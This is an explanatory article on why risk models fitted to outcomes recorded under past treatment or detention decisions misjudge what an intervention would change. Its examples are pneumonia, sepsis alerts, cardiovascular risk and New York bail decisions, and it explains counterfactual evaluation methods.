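# Why models trained under existing conditions misjudge outcomes that interventions would change

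## What a model learns from outcomes recorded under existing decisions

A risk model estimates how likely a person with given characteristics is to, for example, die within a month of entering hospital, miss a court date or default on a loan. Developers build one by fitting a statistical model that links people's characteristics to their outcomes in records of past cases. Hospitals, courts, welfare agencies and banks use the estimates to help decide whom to treat, detain, investigate or refuse.

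While the records were accumulating, doctors were treating the patients who looked most at risk, and judges were jailing some defendants. Each recorded outcome is therefore what happened to a person after a doctor or judge had acted. A model can predict these outcomes very accurately and still be far off about what would happen to the same person under a different decision, which is often what the user wants to know.

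### Two possible outcomes, one of them on record

X stands for a person's recorded features, such as age, blood pressure or earlier arrests. The decision T is 1 if the person received the intervention and 0 if not. The outcome Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The historical policy is the rule or habit that doctors, judges or officials followed when the data was recorded.

Statisticians define two potential outcomes for each person, Y(1) with the intervention and Y(0) without it. The recorded outcome is the one that matches the decision taken, so Y = T·Y(1) + (1 − T)·Y(0), where T is 1 if the person received the intervention and 0 otherwise. Nobody observes the other outcome. If a patient took a statin and had no heart attack, we can't tell from her record whether the drug prevented one or she would not have had one anyway.

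A model fitted to predict Y from X estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among people with features X. Someone deciding whether to intervene usually needs E[Y(0) | X], the risk without intervention. Coston, Mishler and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) that most risk tools in medicine, criminal justice and education reflect risk under the historical policy, although they are meant to inform a choice between decisions.

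The two quantities are related by simple averaging. Let π(X) be the share of people with features X who received the intervention. Provided X includes everything that swayed both the decision and the outcome,

E[Y | X] = (1 − π(X)) · E[Y(0) | X] + π(X) · E[Y(1) | X].

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) derives a more general version that averages over influences missing from the data. The recorded risk is a mixture of untreated and treated risk, weighted by how often similar people were treated. Recorded outcomes therefore partly reflect past decisions, which is called decision dependency.

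Suppose a hospital sees two groups of patients.

| | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Share who get treatment | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 5% | 90% | 7.5% |
| Group B | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9.8% |

For group A the sum is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%, and for group B it is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 8% = 9.8%. A model fitted to these records ranks group B as riskier, although group A's risk without treatment is three times as high. The model fits the records correctly, but group A's recorded risk is low because the hospital treats nearly all of its patients.

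With 1,000 patients in each group, the historical policy led to 75 events in group A and 98 in group B, or 173 in total. If a manager short of beds follows the ranking and treats only group B, the expected total is 380, with 300 events in group A and 80 in group B. Treating only group A would have led to 150 events in total.

These gaps can be large in real data too. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) used records of 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, they estimate a 59–62% risk of dying within ten years if nobody received transplants, compared with about 43% under the transplant practice of the time. The two estimates are closer at age 70, because fewer patients of that age receive a transplant. A patient might reasonably ask for either figure, but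 developers do not always make clear which one their model gives. An earlier review covered 16 models of death on dialysis, and the developers of five did not report how they had handled transplants.

Treatment may also begin after the prediction. The developers of QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, chose people who were not taking statins at the outset but ignored any statins they started later. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call such later starts treatment drop-in. Doctors who offer statins to high scorers implicitly read the score as the risk without treatment. If statins work and some people in the data started them, the score underestimates that risk, and some patients who need statins will not get them.

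### Four ways such a model can mislead

The problem in the hospital example is that the recorded outcomes already reflect past treatment. For the same reason, a well-known model of pneumonia deaths rated asthma patients as low-risk, because hospitals had been treating them so intensively. Everyone in data like these has a recorded outcome, but for many people it resulted from a decision other than the one under study.

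In other cases, the outcome is missing. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have missed a court date. Such data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for people who received one of the possible decisions. A model trained on a bank's repayment records learns only from applicants whom loan officers judged an acceptable risk, so its estimates for everyone else are extrapolations.

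A model can also become inaccurate when the conditions that produced its data change. Suppose the hospital loses staff and can treat only half of group A. The recorded risk in that group rises from 7.5% to 17.5%, even though the patients and the drug are the same. Mishler and Dalmasso prove that a change in how people make decisions is enough to shift E[Y | X], even if the population stays the same. The untreated risk, Y(0), does not change in that case. For this reason Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, regard models of pooled historical outcomes as brittle and expect models of potential outcomes to be more robust. But a recession changes how long people stay unemployed without help, which changes Y(0) itself and makes both kinds of model out of date.

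Predictions can also change behaviour and so influence the outcomes they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. Some are self-fulfilling. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap*, cite predictive policing, where a high-risk label brings more police to a neighbourhood and they make more arrests, whatever the true crime rate. Others are self-defeating, as when a high risk score prompts a treatment that prevents the predicted outcome.

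These problems often occur together. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe an employment office that wants to predict long-term unemployment and use the predictions to allocate support. Job seekers who used to get priority found work partly because of the support, so the model underestimates their risk. When the office follows the model and moves the support elsewhere, these job seekers lose the help that kept their estimated risk low.

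### Why a held-out test finds nothing wrong

Developers normally check a model on a test set, which is a portion of the records they held back from fitting. They look in particular at calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% will have the event. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who had the event above those who did not. Its usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

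In the hospital example, the model is perfectly calibrated on held-out records. Its predictions, 7.5% and 9.8%, match the frequencies in the test set, apart from chance variation. With groups of equal size, its AUC is about 0.54, which is poor but better than chance. A model that predicted the true untreated risks, 30% and 10%, would do worse on both calibration and AUC. It would seem to overstate group A's risk fourfold, and its AUC would be 0.46. But when both models are scored against what would have happened without treatment, the second has an AUC of 0.66 and the first has 0.34.

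*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes the same illusion in audits of clinical scores. If high scorers in some subgroup systematically get an effective treatment, a score that is well calibrated for risk without treatment will appear to overestimate that subgroup's risk.

Coston and colleagues made the comparison on 100,000 artificial cases for which they knew both potential outcomes. Treatment cut the risk to a tenth of its untreated level, and 55% of the cases received it. The recorded risk averaged 0.17 and the untreated risk 0.40. On separate test cases, the ordinary model scored better than a model of untreated risk against recorded outcomes, but worse against the true untreated outcomes. Testing on the untreated cases alone was also inaccurate, because those cases were not typical of the whole population.

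Testing on held-out data misses the other problems for simpler reasons. A bank's held-out data has the same gaps as the rest of its data, so refused applicants are missing from both, and it ends on the same date, before any reform. If it was collected before the model went into use, it also records behavior that the model's scores had not yet influenced. A larger test set would not fix these problems, because it would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

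Robert Lucas made a version of this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), about the large statistical models economists used to compare policies. He granted that the models forecast well over short horizons but argued that this had no bearing on whether they could predict the effects of a new policy. Comparisons of policies made with them were, he wrote, "invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period". His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his account, suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, so an economist will find a stable relation between inflation and output as long as average inflation stays steady. If the government then permanently raises inflation to increase output, suppliers come to expect the higher inflation and the gain disappears. Lucas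 claimed little originality and named Frank Knight, Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen among his forerunners. In his example, suppliers change their behaviour because the policy has changed, whereas in the hospital the risks with and without treatment stay the same and only the share of patients treated changes.

### What it takes to estimate the missing risk

The obvious remedy is to fit the model only to the untreated people in the hospital's records. This works under three assumptions, which together make E[Y | X, T = 0] equal to E[Y(0) | X].

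Ignorability means that, among people with the same recorded features, the past decision was unrelated to their potential outcomes, as if treatment had been assigned by lottery. The assumption fails whenever the decision-maker saw something that the data lack. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge or caseworker who goes by a person's demeanour. Suppose the doctors in the hospital example withheld treatment from the sturdiest-looking tenth of group A. Those patients might have a risk of 12%, and a model fitted to them would assign 12% to the whole group. No one could detect the error from the records alone, because that would require knowing how the treated patients would have fared without treatment.

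Overlap is the requirement that people with each set of features had some chance of receiving the decision under study. If the hospital had treated everyone in group A, it would have no records from which to learn the 30%. Software would still produce a number by extrapolating from other patients. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, suspect that overlap often fails, since people often assemble prediction data for several purposes at once without asking who was eligible for the treatment.

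Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a person who received a decision is that person's potential outcome under that decision. This requires the recorded treatment to be a single treatment, rather than several that share a billing code. It also requires that one person's treatment not affect other people's outcomes, a condition that fails when a vaccine also protects the recipient's neighbours.

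Adding treatment to the list of features does not remove the need for these assumptions. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, note that ordinary models commonly give blood-pressure drugs a coefficient of the wrong sign, as though the drugs caused heart disease. This is probably because people take them when they are already at risk. The paper is about prediction under intervention, which means estimating a person's outcome under a stated treatment plan instead of under usual care. One approach is to fix the drug's coefficient at a value from randomised trials, but the model can then count the drug's benefit twice at the second visit. If a patient's systolic pressure has fallen from 140 to 130 on the drug, the model lowers the predicted risk once for taking the drug and again for the lower reading. Sperrin and colleagues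 avoid this by continuing to use the reading from before treatment.

The test has to change along with the model. Boyer and colleagues show how to estimate a model's performance under an intended policy by weighting the test records. For a model of untreated risk, their method weights each untreated patient by the inverse of that patient's chance of going untreated. In group A that chance was one in ten, so each of the 100 untreated patients counts ten times, and their 30 events represent the 300 that the whole group would have had without treatment. The method can evaluate even a badly specified model, but it requires the same three assumptions and a sound estimate of those chances.

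Knowing the untreated risk is still not enough to decide whom to treat, because the people at highest risk do not always benefit most from treatment. Group A happens to have both the higher risk and the larger benefit, 25 percentage points against 2. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, an October 2026 review, finds that most available models in that field estimate prognosis under observed care, and notes that a high predicted risk does not show that a particular therapy would help.

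### When the recorded-outcome model is the right one

An insurer that will not change anyone's care should include the effect of treatment in its forecast, because the treatment will continue. To set aside money for next year's claims from groups A and B, it should expect 75 and 98 events per thousand patients. If it planned for the untreated risk of 300 per thousand in group A, it would set aside far too much. According to Van Geloven and colleagues, such forecasts require that about the same share of patients start treatment as in the original data, in every subgroup that the model distinguishes. They call this a very strong assumption, and nobody can test it in advance.

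Ordinary prediction can also guide a decision that barely affects the predicted outcome. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recount a 2015 argument by Kleinberg and co-authors about hip and knee replacement. Patients who die within months of the operation do not live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the costs. If the surgery has little effect on mortality after the first month, a forecast of deaths over the rest of the year is enough to identify people who should not have it. Deciding who should go first also requires knowing how much a new joint would help each patient, which differs among patients with the same risk of death.

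## Pneumonia and sepsis: treatment hidden in medical records

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk came from a large American research project in the mid-1990s. Its aim was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The researchers hoped to try machine learning in a clinical trial. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why they did not use the most accurate models on patients.

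### The asthma rule

Those models were neural networks, which pass a patient's features through layers of fitted weights that are hard to interpret. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each feature a single weight and adds up the results. On a second dataset of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, the neural networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

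The researchers also tested a less accurate program that derives readable if-then rules from data. One rule it derived was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This pattern was real, though it made no medical sense. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk below that of other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. As with group A in the earlier example, their recorded risk was mostly the risk with treatment.

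That explanation came from medical knowledge. The second dataset has 46 features per patient, covering medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. None of them records the care the patient later received, so someone with only the data could not have found out why asthmatics did so well.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks contained the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the features or by retraining without the asthmatics. They gave up on the networks because of the faults they had not found. Doctors might also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for instance, and a network trained on the results might recommend sending these women home. Logistic regression had the same fault with asthma, but the researchers could see the weight responsible and change it, so they chose that method.

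They gave up some measured accuracy, but the loss in useful accuracy may be smaller than the AUCs suggest. A flexible model can rank recorded deaths better by reproducing the hospitals' treatment habits more closely.

### What the additive model found

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a model that was both flexible and readable. A generalised additive model has the form

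g(E[Y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here g converts a probability into log odds, β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers a few pairs of features whose combination also affects the risk. Because the model adds these terms, a doctor can graph each one and examine it separately. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs. The researchers fitted it to 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which is much harder to interpret.

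The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as it had in the 1990s. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the original project had missed both of these problems with the model. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since such patients may get care earlier and get more of it, but they wanted further investigation before changing either term.

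Doctors' decisions affect other terms less obviously. Patients with no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, which can point to kidney damage, are recorded as zero. The model gives them a lower risk, apparently because doctors tend to skip the test for people who look well. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump may reflect retirement's effect on insurance and activity. For the second, the researchers suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though it could also be an artefact of the fitting. The graph doesn't separate the effects of frailty and reduced treatment on this second jump.

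### Does editing the asthma term repair the model?

Caruana and colleagues propose that an expert either delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each repair takes minutes and leaves the other terms unchanged.

Deleting the asthma term gives an asthmatic the same risk score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma. That score is better, but still too low if asthmatics are at much higher risk without hospital care. Other terms may also still understate their risk. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are separate features, and many asthmatics have one or both, so those terms can reflect part of the benefit of intensive care. Refitting the model without asthma could make them reflect more of it.

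Redrawing the asthma term means choosing a specific value for it. For a patient at the average risk of 10.86%, adding 0.5 to the log odds gives a risk of about 17%, and adding 1.5 gives about 35%. An expert may be confident that the term should be positive without knowing which of these is closer to the truth. The data can't show which, because hospitals sent asthmatics to intensive care so routinely that few went without it, a problem known as a failure of overlap. Testing on held-out data doesn't help either, since the original term fits the recorded deaths better than any corrected one would.

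Someone also has to notice the fault, which was easy with asthma because the model had the direction wrong. If a condition instead tripled the odds of death for patients treated at home but raised them by only half for patients treated in hospital, the fitted term would point in the expected direction. A doctor would probably approve it, even though it would badly understate the danger of sending such patients home.

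Larger models are harder to inspect. The same paper describes a model of hospital readmission with 4,456 terms, which it acknowledges is too many for experts to examine carefully. It suggests sorting the terms by importance, or looking only at those that matter for a particular patient, often fewer than a hundred. This makes individual predictions easier to check, but the doctor still has to recognise when what looks like an ordinary risk factor is actually an effect of treatment.

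A larger problem may affect every term in the model, not only the one for asthma. The features include whether a patient was readmitted and whether he or she came in through the emergency room, which suggests that the data cover only hospital admissions. If so, the model estimates the risk of dying with hospital care, but the decision was about who could do without it. The two risks are probably close for a healthy 30-year-old but may differ for an older patient who recovered on intravenous antibiotics, and editing one term would not fix this. Good data on untreated patients would require hospitals to withhold care from some people who seem to need it, which, as Caruana and colleagues note, is usually unethical.

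### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

In the pneumonia data, intensive care changed the outcome but was not among the inputs. Sepsis treatment also changes the outcome, but models often include it in their inputs. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, so hospitals want a warning as soon as possible.

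Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Its first version included antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture may already suspect sepsis. If the score then rises, the prediction may well be correct, but the doctor learns nothing from it.

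In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they used the highest score up to each of three cut-off times. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (which rises in severe illness), taken as a sign that clinicians were acting on a suspicion of sepsis. They counted a score of six or more as an alert, as the hospital did.

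| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

At the last cut-off, the model did no better than chance. Only 5% of its alerts were right, about the share of all stays that involved sepsis. The middle row shows the usual way to test such models, which looks fairer than it is. The patient does not yet officially have sepsis, but in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had already ordered a test or treatment by then.

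The AUC depended on which type of order Kamran and colleagues used as the cut-off. It was 0.53 when they counted only scores from before a blood culture, and 0.61, hardly lower than in the usual test, when they counted only scores from before fluids. Doctors may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this difference fits the idea that the model's scores reflected their suspicion.

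But earlier prediction is also harder for any model. As a check, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of the drop in Epic's model might have occurred even if it hadn't depended on orders. Using each stay's highest score may have contributed, because patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and had far more time to receive one high score.

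Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, warn against reading such differences as a measure of what clinical judgement contributes, because each cut-off also changes the mix of patients and the time left to predict. They also distinguish the problem from data leakage, in which a model gets information from after the time of the prediction. An antibiotic order is already in the record when the model uses it, so a check for leakage would not flag it. Such orders can be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models using only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the performance of published models based on full records.

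Doctors' decisions also help determine who counts as having had sepsis. Under a common research definition, a patient must have shown signs of organ dysfunction, had a body-fluid culture taken and received antibiotics. This excludes patients whom nobody treated and patients whose doctors acted early enough to prevent the organ damage. If the model had warned about a patient in the second group, the evaluation would record a false alarm.

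### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases the model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

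This is good evidence that a sepsis model can rank patients accurately before clinicians visibly respond, and a reason not to apply the 2024 result to every Epic model. The new version still uses clinicians' actions, including medication and procedures, as features (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026), but it evidently depends on them much less. Some doubt remains, because a doctor may be worried for an hour before ordering anything, and staff may measure the patient's pulse more often during that hour. The alerts were also live during the study. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have prompted some of the orders that later defined a case, although sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels.

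The model had a high AUC, but at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the untuned second version silently in three hospitals around Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when scored once per stay and 0.62 when scored prediction by prediction, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The once-per-stay method uses each septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, and ward staff cannot know when that window begins. The tuned versions had prediction-level AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon, but Wong and colleagues still counted 21 to 35 alerts for every case caught.

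According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version of the model in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Do the alerts save lives?

A hospital cannot judge whether an alert helps patients by its accuracy before treatment begins. Staff may ignore a good warning, and a late warning may still speed up an order that a doctor was already considering. The evidence on whether alerts speed up treatment is mixed. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* covers a study in which patients with sepsis received antibiotics sooner and left hospital earlier. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and co-authors that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

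*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compares 86,884 encounters in one health system before clinicians could see Epic's scores with 14,254 in the four months afterwards. The researchers fitted models to the earlier period and used them to predict outcomes in the later period without the alerts. The predicted death rate was 1.82%, and the actual rate was 1.21%. Long stays and antibiotic use were also lower than predicted.

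A model of outcomes under the old conditions is appropriate here because the researchers want to compare against those conditions. But the estimated effect of the alerts also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, and its size suggests that other things did change. A fall from 1.82% to 1.21% means a third fewer deaths than expected. If sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in this health system, as it does nationally, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. The dates and totals also imply about 195 encounters a day before the launch and 111 a day after it, so the patients in the two periods may have been rather different. The alerts may well have helped, but probably by much less than the estimate.

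The evidence for other sepsis alerts is similar. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, discusses two non-randomised studies that reported relative reductions in deaths of about 17% and 19%. The study that reported the 19% reduction compared patients whose care teams confirmed an alert within three hours with patients whose teams did not. Teams may respond faster when patients are obviously ill or when more staff are on shift, and both affect survival in their own right.

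### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

Prediction under intervention estimates a patient's risk under a stated treatment plan, so it deals with hidden treatment more directly than editing a model's terms or moving its cut-offs. Sperrin and colleagues developed a version for heart disease and stroke.

Jane, an example patient, is a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model, whose drug coefficient has the wrong sign, estimates her ten-year risk at 15.32% without blood-pressure drugs and 17.68% with them. Taken literally, these estimates mean she should avoid the drugs. Fixing the coefficient at a value from published trials reverses the order, to 17.25% without the drugs and 12.79% with them. But if she takes the drugs and her pressure falls to 120, this second model estimates her risk at 11.05%, because it counts part of the benefit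 twice.

The two-component model splits the work. The first component is an ordinary prediction model, which estimates Jane's risk if she carries on with her current treatment. Whether she takes blood-pressure drugs at her first visit can stay in it as a clue to her health, and a coefficient of the wrong sign does no harm there, since nobody uses it to work out what starting the drugs would do. The second component handles every later change and takes its numbers from published reviews and meta-analyses. In its simplest form,

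log hazard now = baseline log hazard + β · (risk factors now − risk factors at the first visit).

The hazard is the rate at which heart attacks and strokes occur among people who have not yet had either. Each extra point of systolic pressure multiplies it by 1.025. Jane starts with a risk of 16.88%. If drugs lower her pressure by 20 points, her hazard is multiplied by 1.025⁻²⁰, or about 0.61, and her risk falls to about 10.7%. If they lower it by only 10 points, her risk is about 13.5%. When she returns with a reading of 120, the model compares it with the original 140 and gives 10.7% again, apart from the effect of her being older.

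Sperrin and colleagues fitted their models to the records of four million people in Britain, using half for development and half for testing. An earlier design, which built the published effects of blood pressure, weight and cholesterol into a single model, had an average calibration error of 0.5 percentage points. The two-component model reduced this to 0.1, but it requires the doctor's software to keep a record of the first visit indefinitely, even if the patient changes practice.

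The calibration figures barely test whether the drug effects are right, because the researchers used the same published effects in the model and to adjust the outcomes of people whose treatment had differed from the plan under test. They also tried a more independent check, dropping people from the data when they departed from the plan and giving more weight to those who remained. The two-component model was miscalibrated by that check, but the check looked unreliable. It relied heavily on a small number of people, and treatment effects estimated under the same assumptions came out in the wrong direction. Hidden differences between treated and untreated patients had probably distorted it. Sperrin and colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to evaluate such models without circularity.

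The method works best where trials have already measured the effect of treatment, as they have for blood-pressure drugs and statins. For pneumonia, it would need an estimate of how intensive care affects asthmatics. No ethics committee would approve a trial that sent asthmatics home at random, so the estimate would have to come from expert judgement, as it does when someone redraws the asthma term.

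In sepsis, doctors adjust fluids and drugs over hours as the patient responds, so each decision depends on the results of earlier ones. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* that ignorability and overlap must then hold at every decision. Overlap is doubtful because American quality measures encourage hospitals to treat suspected sepsis early. Most patients with clear signs therefore get antibiotics quickly, and hospital records contain few similar patients who waited, which makes the risk of waiting hard to estimate.

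## Bail in New York: outcomes seen only for people who were released

Bail records have no useful outcome for the defendants who worried judges most, whereas the hospital data had an outcome for every patient, even if treatment had altered it. In New York City, a judge sees each defendant soon after arrest, usually for a few minutes (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*). The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, demand bail (money or other security that the defendant loses by missing court), order supervised release, or refuse bail. Judges are supposed to release people unless there is a high risk that they will miss court or commit a crime before trial.

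Someone in jail can do neither of these things, so the records include them only for released defendants. This is called the selective labels problem. A developer who wants to show that an algorithm would choose better than judges has to work out how the people in jail would have behaved if released, using evidence from the decision system the developer hopes to improve. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) treats this difficulty as the core of the problem.

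Detention is the intervention here, so T is 1 for a jailed defendant, and Y(0) is 1 for a defendant who would miss court if released.

### How wide the range is without assumptions

Suppose judges hear 1,000 cases and release 700 defendants, of whom 105 (15%) miss a court date. How many would have missed one if the judges had released everybody? If all 300 jailed defendants would have turned up, the answer is still 105, or 10.5% of the total. If none of them would have, it is 405, or 40.5%. In general,

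P(T = 0) · E[Y | T = 0] ≤ E[Y(0)] ≤ P(T = 0) · E[Y | T = 0] + P(T = 1).

These are called worst-case bounds, and the distance between them equals the share of defendants in jail, so more cases would not narrow it. At New York's average release rate of 73%, the distance would be 27 percentage points.

The bounds are tighter for an algorithm that mostly agrees with the judges. Suppose it would also release 700 people, 600 of whom the judges released too. If 60 of those 600 missed court, only the outcomes of the other 100, whom the judges jailed, are uncertain. The algorithm's total is between 60 and 160, compared with the judges' 105, so it beats the judges if fewer than 45 of the 100 would have missed court. This question is more useful because a court may have some idea whether 45% is plausible, though it can't answer the question from the records alone.

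Analysts can bound a model's accuracy in the same way. In the slides *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Johnson (2018) fills in the missing outcomes twice, first assuming that every jailed defendant would have done what the model predicted, and then assuming that every one would have done the opposite.

A common shortcut is to assume ignorability, which means that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded features. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) instead represents what only the judge saw, such as demeanour, by an unrecorded variable u that affects both the decision and the outcome. An analyst can then vary the assumed strength of u's effects and check whether the algorithm still looks better than the judge, though the actual strength remains a matter of judgement.

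### The contraction method

Because judges differ in leniency, researchers can test an algorithm without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues call their method contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and try it on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases from the same pool. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 162 of them miss court. The stricter judge releases 700, and 105 of them miss court.

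The analyst starts with the lenient judge's cases. The 100 people she jailed stay in jail. The algorithm ranks the 900 she released by predicted risk, and the analyst removes the riskiest 200, as if the court had jailed them too. That leaves 700 people, which matches the stricter judge's release rate. The lenient judge actually released all 700, so their outcomes are on record and the analyst can count how many missed court, say 77.

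| | Cases | Released | Missed court | Share of released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 1,000 | 900 | 162 | 18% |
| Stricter judge | 1,000 | 700 | 105 | 15% |
| Lenient judge's cases after contraction | 1,000 | 700 | 77 | 11% |

The stricter judge chose better than chance. The defendants she released missed 105 court dates, while jailing 200 of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants at random would have left about 126. The algorithm did better still, with 77 at the same release rate. This comparison holds even though the stricter judge could see things missing from the data, because any benefit from using them is already included in her 105.

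An analyst can simulate jailing more of the people whom the lenient judge released, but can't simulate releasing the people she jailed, because there is no record of how they would have behaved if released. Contraction therefore can't be used to evaluate release rates above 90% in this example.

The comparison also requires near-random assignment of cases. If the lenient judge sat in a courtroom that handled mostly shoplifting, her 700 might have been safer regardless of what the algorithm did. Analysts therefore compare judges who worked in the same court during the same period, where assignment depended mainly on the rota. They need to know which judge heard each case, and they need enough cases from lenient judges. A judge with a small caseload may appear the most lenient by chance, and a count of missed court dates among a few dozen people is very noisy.

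A subtler limitation concerns the 100 people who stay in jail. The lenient judge picked them, perhaps for good reasons that are not in the data, so contraction tests the algorithm together with her screening. On its own, the algorithm might have released 20 of them and jailed 20 others instead. In the worst case, this would raise its total from 77 to 97, still below 105. With 40 such swaps, the total could reach 117, and the comparison would no longer show which was better. The method is most reliable when the most lenient judge releases nearly everyone, or when the algorithm agrees with her about whom to jail.

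*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls earlier uses of differences between judges largely heuristic and gives them a more rigorous basis. It treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects the outcome only by influencing a decision. Because judges are assigned at random, the assignment is unrelated to defendants' hidden traits, but it still affects who is released because some judges are more lenient than others. With this setup, one can work out which conditions determine a model's true error rate exactly and which only narrow it to a range.

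### The New York simulation

The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to train a machine-learning model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. According to a policy digest by the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, also titled *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the risk of failing to appear was the only legal basis for release decisions in the city's non-felony cases. Kleinberg and colleagues simplified the decision to release or detention, leaving out whether to set bail and how much.

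They then simulated a city in which the algorithm ranked all defendants and the court jailed the riskiest. The algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here means failure to appear in court. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), a later article based on the study, makes this clear by describing a 42% cut in the jail population with no rise in missed court dates.

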